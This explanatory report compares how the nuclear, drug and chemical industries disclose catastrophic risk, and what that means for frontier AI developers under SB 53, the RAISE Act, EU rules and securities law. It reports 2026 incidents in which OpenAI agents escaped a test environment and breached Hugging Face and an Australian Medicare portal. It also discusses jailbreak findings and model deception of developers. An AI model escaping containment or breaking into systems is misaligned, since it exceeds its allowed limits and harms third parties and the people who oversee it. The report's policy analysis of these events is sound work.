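# How the nuclear, drug and chemical industries disclose catastrophic risks, and what carries over to AI

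## Rare disasters, AI capability tests and the basic rules of disclosure

Catastrophic-risk disclosure means telling outsiders what disasters a company's product or plant could cause and what evidence there is on how likely they are. In the United States, three industries have done this for decades under very different rules. Nuclear utilities report listed kinds of mishap to a federal regulator. Drug developers tell investors when a trial goes badly wrong. Chemical producers estimate how far a toxic cloud from their plants could travel and share the result with local emergency planners. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a similar problem because they sometimes find dangerous abilities when testing their models and have to decide whom to tell. People who work on AI policy disagree about which of the three industries these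 developers should copy, and some think they should copy none.

### Tail risk

A tail risk is a harm that is very unlikely in any one year but enormous if it happens. The name comes from the thin end, or tail, of a graph of possible outcomes. A reactor meltdown is the standard example. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe damage each year. The chance over a forty-year life is about 0.4 percent, so the plant's owner can reasonably expect never to see it. But a country with a hundred such plants runs them for 4,000 plant-years over the same period, and its chance of at least one severe accident is about one in three.

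Accident records are little help in measuring risks like this. A plant ten times as dangerous would still have a 96 percent chance of getting through its forty years undamaged, compared with 99.6 percent for the safer one, so the two would probably look identical from outside. To tell them apart, someone has to study pump failures, inspection results and near misses, and at first most of that evidence is inside the company. If a disaster costs more than the company is worth, shareholders lose only their shares and other people bear the rest.

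*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) roughly defines extreme harm from AI as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disruption on the order of a war between states. The definition includes no probability, and no one has decades of failure data from which to calculate one. Not everyone would agree that such harm is unlikely. The paper cites a 2022 survey in which 36 percent of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

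### What a capability test measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable catastrophic harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems unaided. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine such capabilities, including deceiving people, building new AI systems and copying itself onto other machines. They distinguished these tests from "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Their cautious rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends by itself.

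In a hypothetical test, a developer builds a replica of a mid-sized company's computer network, with ordinary defenses, and gives its new model 20 attempts to get from one employee's laptop to the payroll server without human help. Before the test, the developer wrote down a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and set it at five successes. The new model succeeds eight times, while the previous model never succeeded. Under its own policy, the developer must delay the release until it has better filters against hacking requests and tighter security around the model's files.

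The result of eight successes in 20 attempts applies to one model in one artificial network. With so few attempts, the model's underlying success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 19 and 64 percent, a range that includes the developer's 25 percent threshold. A team with better tools or more patience might have achieved 14 successes with the same model. The result is also not the probability of a disaster, which would depend on how many people want to attempt an attack, whether they can get around the filters and how well real networks are defended. Shevlane and colleagues remark that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. Unlike the meltdown figure above, which was a chance per year, the capability result is a success rate per attempt.

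Evaluations can come from the developer's own staff, outside researchers it gives access to the model, or independent auditors. Shevlane and colleagues wanted all three, but considered internal evaluation irreplaceable because staff know the model's design and can examine it more deeply than outsiders can. They also wanted developers to report results and risk assessments to outsiders. The best-informed testers therefore work for the company with the most to lose from a bad result.

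### What there is to disclose, and who might want it

A company might disclose a general hazard, a test finding, a near miss or an accident. For the developer in the example, the general hazard is that criminals could use its models to break into computers. That was true before anyone ran a test, and admitting it does the developer little harm. The test finding is the eight successes in 20. It would be a near miss if a customer used the released model to get halfway into a real bank's computers before the developer noticed and closed the account. If the customer got all the way in, it would be an accident.

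Some AI accidents have already happened, though not on the scale that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) described rogue AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) hacking websites such as Hugging Face, where programmers share AI models.

Outsiders can learn different things from each of these kinds of news. They can't learn how the latest model performed from a statement of general hazard, which would read the same whether the model scored zero or 20. A test finding is specific and comes early, possibly before release, but it is hard to interpret. Near misses are better evidence about the real world, because they show that a harmful chain of events can start there and which safeguard stopped it. An accident leaves little to interpret, but it comes too late to warn its victims. These categories can overlap.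 When a patient dies from an experimental drug, the death is both a test finding and an accident, because the drug is being tested on people.

Different audiences can act on a disclosure in different ways. Investors want to know what their shares are worth, and they can sell. A regulator may be able to order a company to stop, and it can often receive details in confidence. Other companies can check their own products for the same fault, but the disclosing company may not want to help its competitors. People exposed to the harm can prepare for it, protest or move away. A planner can identify the people at risk from a chemical plant by drawing a circle around it on a map, but that method doesn't work for an AI model that customers reach over the internet.

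Under tiered disclosure, a company can give different audiences different amounts of detail about the same finding. For example, the regulator might read full records of the 20 attempts, while the public learns only that the model crossed a threshold.

Each of the three older industries has a characteristic form of disclosure that serves one audience above the others.

| Industry | Main audience | Characteristic disclosure |
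|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The regulator | Licensee event report: a written account that a plant must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after a listed kind of event |
| Drug development | Investors | Announcement that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stopped a trial (a clinical hold) or has declined to approve a drug (a complete response letter) |
| Chemicals | The people exposed | Worst-case scenario: the largest toxic or flammable release that a plant must model, whatever its likelihood |

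The table is simplified. Drug developers must give the FDA far more safety data than they give shareholders, and most nuclear event reports are public. No industry in the table discloses mainly to other companies, though American nuclear utilities run a shared body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that passes lessons between plants.

### The US securities rules

Securities law, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces, covers what AI developers tell investors, much as it does for companies in other industries. Separate AI laws cover what developers must report to governments.

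The central idea in securities disclosure is materiality. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold. This test is narrower than whether the information matters to the world, and the difference can be large for tail risks. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $500 billion. The average cost is $50 million a year, or 0.0025 percent of the company's value. An investor who looked only at that average would see little reason for concern, though people living with the danger might see more.

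Yet the same test result could be material simply because it delays a product. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to make hard promises to investors or customers about release dates, so that they can hold a model back if a result is worrying. A listed developer that has made such promises and then gets eight out of 20 may well have something material to disclose, however remote the catastrophe.

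Risk factors are statements in a company's securities filings about what could make the investment lose value. They appear in the prospectus when a company first sells shares to the public, as Anthropic's did, and again in each annual report. They tend to describe general hazards.

Between regular filings, a listed company announces certain events on Form 8-K, in most cases within four business days. The SEC's list of these events includes bankruptcy, the departure of a chief executive and, since a 2023 rule, a material cyberattack on the company itself. The list does not specifically mention dangerous-capability results, but a company can voluntarily file an 8-K about anything it thinks shareholders should know.

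A listed company has no general duty to publish material information as soon as it learns of it. Courts treat silence as lawful unless a specific rule requires the company to speak. Suppose that the eight successes are material and that the developer learns of them on a Tuesday in the middle of a quarter. It usually doesn't have to disclose them that day. But executives who know the result may not trade the company's shares until the public knows it too. If one of them mentions it privately to a fund manager, the company has to tell the whole market. If the chief executive says on television that the company's models cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, the company can face a fraud claim, because a company that chooses to speak may not leave out facts that make its statement misleading. When the next quarterly report is due, the company must update its risk factors if they have changed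 materially.

The wait for that next report may get longer. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, as the law firm Orrick explained in *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Semiannual Reporting by Reporting Companies* (2026). It was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticized it for overstating the benefits and understating the harms. If a company chose the new schedule, a finding made just after one report could stay out of its regular filings for about twice as long.

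A second possible change concerns Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must put in their filings. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, is reviewing the regulation. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation points out in *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) that its individual requirements, or line items, carry no general exemption for immaterial information. Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, reported that a few of more than 100 comment letters contained requests for a general exemption, an idea that dates back to at least 2015. If the SEC adopted one and later wrote a line item for capability tests, a developer could leave out a bad result that it judged immaterial.

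### Which AI developers have public shareholders

Until mid-2026, these rules applied to frontier AI mainly through conglomerates. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been publicly traded for many years, but AI models are only one of each company's businesses, and a test result has to be very bad to matter to a company that size.

The rocket company SpaceX, which merged in February 2026 with xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, was the first of the newer developers to go public. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on June 12. Elon Musk held 82.4 percent of the votes after the sale, according to Wheatley (2026) in *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk's SpaceX pops 20%*. Other investors can sell their shares if a filing alarms them, but they cannot outvote him.

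Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, but lost over half of that gain by mid-afternoon.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is not publicly traded. On June 8, 2026, it announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had recently sent the SEC a draft of Form S-1, the registration document for a first public sale of shares. It had not settled on a date and thought some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Wheatley (2026) explained in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* that a confidential filing lets regulators review a company's finances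 before prospective investors see them.

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a 2026 listing, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Safety was probably not the only reason. Ma recalls that OpenAI was already leaning toward a delay in June, when a leading consideration was how quickly SpaceX's shares had fallen after their first jump. Altman also said OpenAI wants to stay free to put its mission first, even when its shareholders would not clearly gain. For now OpenAI files no 8-Ks and publishes no risk factors, although the ban on misleading investors also covers private share sales.

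## What frontier AI developers report now, and to whom

The large frontier developers publish two kinds of document about the dangers of their models, whether or not they have public shareholders. A safety framework is a standing policy that lists the abilities the company worries about, the thresholds it has set and what it will do if a model crosses one. A system card, also called a model card or model report, is released with a particular model and describes its test results. Companies began publishing both voluntarily. California has required the largest developers to publish them since January 2026, but the companies still decide most of what goes in.

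### System cards and safety frameworks

A typical system card covers what the model is for, how testers probed it, how it scored and which safeguards the developer added. Developers usually also state whether dangerous-capability results cross their own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, collects some examples. OpenAI reported that some models, before it added safeguards, were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices and measured its accuracy on a public set of biology questions. A system card includes only the tests that the developer chose to run and report.

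The first frameworks appeared in September 2023, before there were laws about them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" threshold, and even during development for those that reach "Critical". METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

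| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
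| Testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

METR's list does not include publishing test results as a separate element. Three of the twelve companies (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) had no capability thresholds to compare test results against. Some of the wording was also loose. For example, xAI's framework set out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

Developers' control over the thresholds matters as much as their control over the system cards. In the earlier payroll example, eight successes crossed a threshold of five. If the developer had chosen ten, the same result would have triggered nothing, and the system card could truthfully have reported that the model was below the threshold.

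### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

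The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The casualty threshold is much lower than the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. Investors' losses from falling share prices do not count as property damage.

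A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its use of outside assessors, the risks from models it uses only internally, and its capability thresholds, which the law does not set.

When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

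A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. The clause on theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) applies only if someone dies or is hurt as a result, even if the entire model is copied.

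Only one part of the definition can be met without harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This part excludes deception that emerges in a test designed to elicit it.

A dangerous test result is therefore not an incident under SB 53, and whether anyone outside the company learns of it depends on what the company does with the model. If the developer in the payroll example adds its filters and releases the model, it must publish a summary of the result, though it might replace "eight out of 20" with "the model crossed our threshold and we added safeguards". If it keeps the model for its own engineers, the result may reach the Office of Emergency Services in the next quarterly summary, provided the company has assessed the risk from internal use. If it neither releases nor uses the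 model, it does not have to tell anyone about the result.

The public sees even less. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, with the companies' names removed. The law also bars developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger.

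Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

An early dispute shows how much disclosure depends on what a company writes in its own framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, looked for those tiers in the system cards for three releases between June and September and found none. OpenAI had instead graded the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no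 loss-of-control category, and gave GPT-6 Astra the highest grade for cyber risk. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

If the watchdog is right, OpenAI prominently disclosed one alarming result but left out a different assessment it had promised. Even then, it could owe at most $3 million for three violations. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of the companies' frameworks, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

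*Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53 as trusting companies to choose and disclose their practices while government bodies verify their claims. Much of the verification is still to come. California has yet to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Ziosi says the state must also make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

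### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended law closely follows California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It now also uses revenue to define large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

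The biggest difference for disclosure is the deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, notes that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. But the two periods may start at different points. California counts from discovery. Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), counts from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that spends three weeks working out what its model did could still report on time in New York.

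New York's reports will also go to a more specialized office than California's, which go to an agency whose main work is responding to disasters. The act creates the office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can write further rules, which could require more detailed test results than the statute does. As the act stands, New York probably treats a dangerous test result without an incident much as California does, requiring a summary when the model is released but no 72-hour report.

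### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. The act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining developers of these models.

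Under the code, signatories must report dangerous test results to a regulator even if nothing has gone wrong. They must normally send the Commission's AI Office a model report, with their risk assessment and evaluation results, by the time they put a model on the European market. The disclosure is tiered, with the public getting only summaries of the frameworks and model reports, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Like California's public report, the EU report is required only when a model is released, so a company that tests a model and shelves it doesn't have to send one.

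The code also limits how vague a company's thresholds can be. A passage quoted by METR requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached. A developer therefore has to say in advance what a worse result would look like, whereas SB 53 requires it only to describe how it approaches its thresholds.

The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A signatory must make a first report within two days if its model contributed to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches expressly include the theft of model weights, and they count even if no one is injured. A signatory would therefore have to report such a theft to regulators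 in Brussels within five days, even where it could keep the theft from California's emergency office.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override the state laws, but as of November 29, 2026, it had not. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts so far as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). None of these is a statute. The December 2025 order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the proposed statement, the FTC would treat a state law as pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

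The more serious threat to SB 53 is in the House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The California and New York laws cover those subjects, but because the bill says "new", it may not apply to laws already in force. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any rule more protective than the federal one. Democrats take over the House in January, which improves that version's chances.

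SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Office of Emergency Services may let developers satisfy its incident rules by meeting a federal standard that is at least as strict. In the meantime, companies have begun adopting a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump laid out, Duball reported in October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

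### How the frameworks score

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks so far comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk-management practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It supports each of the 780 scores with quotations from the company's framework and an explanation of the reasoning.

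The overall scores were low, ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median for risk governance, which includes disclosure to outsiders, audits and board oversight, was 20 percent. A company that matched the best practice of any competitor on every governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, and that gap was the widest in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some of the methods for analyzing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, many companies could disclose more now, without waiting for any scientific advance.

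They also found that all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will accept, and that many thresholds relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. They concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

These numbers measure written commitments, and a company could do more or less than it has committed to. The scoring also depends more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is demanding for a young industry. Several companies have since changed their frameworks, and OpenAI has published a new one to comply with SB 53.

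In a newer assessment, a panel of outside experts grades the companies' practices for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute's Summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ each for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceX's AI business a D-, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. The C+ indicates tests of uneven validity with little input from outsiders. Letter grades for risk assessment can't be compared directly with percentages for written commitments, so the two studies do not show whether companies have improved.

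Barton-Cooper and Gleave write mainly about dangerous findings made outside the company. Researchers regularly find jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some of these findings, but for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, researchers must first sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already fixed. The developer then grades the severity against criteria it doesn't publish. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceX's AI business evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. Both work in this field, and Gleave's organization tests models for developers, so they have an interest in better channels as well as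 firsthand knowledge of the current ones.

### The incidents of 2026

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face reported that someone had breached its systems. On July 21, OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had done it during a dangerous-capability evaluation of their cyber abilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). The test environment was supposed to be sealed off, but an agent got out and reached the internet (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026).

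Two days after OpenAI's first statement, Combs (2026) reported calls for more transparency in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 26 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and released a technical report alongside a separate one by METR. The public therefore learned who was responsible about a week after the victim's announcement, and got a detailed explanation five weeks after that. That is fairly quick, but the victim had already made the breach public, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole affair quiet.

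SB 53 did not compel any of these disclosures. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold. That threshold mostly requires death, injury or a billion dollars of damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's broader 2024 bill. OpenAI also wanted a stronger law. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards".

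In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 sends incident reports to a California agency and does not require developers to tell the organization whose systems a model has broken into, so a stricter deadline in the law would not by itself have fixed the delay.

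By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Most were from May or June, so some were months old when they became public. The number is hard to interpret because OpenAI decides what to publish and when. A developer that watches its agents closely and publishes what it finds will have a longer list than one that does neither, and could easily look more dangerous.

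California sued OpenAI on November 16 despite the company's openness. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) also describes the case as being about missing safeguards.

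## The case for leaving it to investor disclosure

Some people would rely less on AI laws like SB 53 and more on the investor protection laws that Congress passed in 1933 and 1934. SpaceX and Anthropic must now follow those laws in full, and a listed company that misleads its shareholders can face claims much larger than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Suppose a false statement about a model's safety inflates the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 2 percent. The shares are overpriced by $30 billion, and people who bought them at that price may be able to recover part of that amount. Securities filings are also open to everyone, including people who own no shares.

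### Existing law or a new AI rule

In its simplest form, this view holds that existing securities law is enough. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) notes that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, argues that materiality should determine what companies disclose. When an SEC advisory committee was recommending AI-specific disclosures in December 2025, Atkins replied that current rules already cover AI's material effects and that the commission should resist writing a requirement for every new technology. Two other commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, argued similarly in 2023 when they voted against the rule on reporting cyberattacks. Uyeda objected that the rule created duties for cybersecurity that existed for no other subject, and Peirce thought it might help hackers more than investors.

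A general standard doesn't require anyone to predict what will matter. In 2020 no regulator would have thought to list "an AI agent escapes from its test environment" among the events that companies must report, but a company would still have had to consider whether such an escape was material. A fixed list can also encourage companies to write something bland under every heading. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, praised the transparency that the present system demands of listed companies.

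Strauss and colleagues, who study AI disclosure at the Social Science Research Council, agree that materiality is the right standard, but they think companies are applying it badly to AI and need specific instructions. They want the SEC to publish guidance on which AI events are material, add an AI item to Form 8-K and require a section on AI in every annual report. They also want more prosecutions of companies that mislead investors about AI.

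### What the courts require

Four court rulings largely determine what a company must tell its investors about an uncertain danger.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a manufacturer had publicly denied being in merger talks while the talks were going on. It argued that such talks don't matter to investors until both sides have agreed on the price and structure of the deal. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both how probable it is and how large it would be for the company. A very small chance of a very large loss can therefore be material, so the test looks well suited to tail risks.

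In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), doctors had told Matrixx about patients who lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy, Zicam. The company argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed, since doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, and investors may reasonably do so too. It added that a handful of reports will not always be material.

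This ruling matters for capability tests because they often have few attempts. In the payroll example, a model with a true success rate of 25 percent, the threshold, would succeed on at least eight of 20 attempts about one time in ten, so the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Under *Matrixx*, the developer could not treat the result as immaterial for that reason alone.

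*Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) limits when investors can sue a company for staying silent about a risk. Macquarie owned tanks that stored a high-sulfur fuel oil, and it did not tell investors that a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel threatened that business. Its share price later fell about 41 percent in a day. The Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a "pure omission", meaning silence that does not make any other statement misleading, even if an SEC rule required the company to speak. The SEC itself can still bring a case.

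The law is stricter about the prospectus, the document in which a company first offers its shares to the public. Investors who buy those shares can sue if the prospectus left out a material fact that the rules required, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company therefore has a strong reason to list every danger it can think of in its prospectus, and less reason to be thorough in later reports.

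The fourth ruling came from a lawsuit against Facebook. The company had warned in an annual report that outsiders could improperly obtain its users' data. Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states let the suit go ahead, ruling that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dropped the case in November 2024 without deciding it. The ruling therefore still binds federal courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. Some courts elsewhere have been less strict.

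How much protection this gives depends on the exact wording of the warning. If the developer in the payroll example writes in its next quarterly report that future models "could" become able to break into company networks, that would probably be misleading, because a model has just done it in a realistic test. If the developer instead writes that criminals could misuse its models, that is still true, because no criminal has yet done so. The developer could then leave out the eight successes and have a good defense under *Macquarie*.

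### Union Carbide before Bhopal

Shareholders have sued over undisclosed catastrophic risk before. On the night of December 2, 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The leak injured over 200,000 people, and John Keenan, a federal judge, put the death toll at 2,100 or more in *In re Union Carbide Class Action Securities Litigation* (Keenan, 1986). Investors who had lost money argued that the company should have warned them and that its financial reports mentioned neither the risks of handling methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked, nor safety defects at the plant.

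Judge Keenan dismissed the investors' suits against Union Carbide in November 1986. He found that the investors had not shown that the alleged omissions made the company's prospectuses and annual reports misleading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A federal judge dismissed suits against Carbide* (1986). He also thought that stockholders should have known about the plant's hazards, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Union Carbide stockholders' suits rejected*.

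Union Carbide may have had a much more specific warning internally. In a separate suit, the Indian government alleged that the company had failed to disclose a safety survey of Bhopal's sister plant in West Virginia, dated September 10, 1984, twelve weeks before the leak. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Government of India Sues Union Carbide on Bhopal Plant Disaster*, the survey acknowledged that a runaway reaction could occur in the tanks that held the gas. If the allegation was right, the survey resembled a bad result from a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the company had identified how a disaster could happen before one did.

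This trial court ruling doesn't bind other judges and came long before the Facebook case, but its reasoning fits well with *Macquarie*. It would worry anyone who hopes shareholder suits will bring out specific findings. If investors should already know that a business is dangerous, a company can argue that new evidence of the danger changes little. An AI developer that has published many pages of general warnings could make the same argument after an accident.

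### Shareholders' losses and everyone else's

Union Carbide paid $470 million in 1989 to settle the Indian government's claims, or less than $2,400 per person if divided among the injured alone. Disclosure based on materiality has a deeper problem because shareholders' losses are limited.

Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that makes its shares worthless and costs the public $10 trillion. In the simplest version of the *Basic* calculation, the expected loss to shareholders is $1.5 trillion divided by 1,000, or $1.5 billion a year, which is 0.1 percent of the company's value. The expected loss to the public is $10 billion a year, almost seven times as much. A worse disaster would increase the public's loss but not the shareholders', because the shares cannot fall below zero.

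| Cost to the public if the event happens | Public's expected loss per year | Shareholders' expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1.5 billion |

No fixed percentage makes a risk material. When SEC staff judge errors in company accounts, they accept 5 percent as a rough starting point but warn against relying on it alone. If the developer used that figure, it would treat the risk as material only once its own expected loss reached $75 billion a year. At that point, the annual chance of disaster would be 1 in 20 and the public's expected annual loss would be $500 billion.

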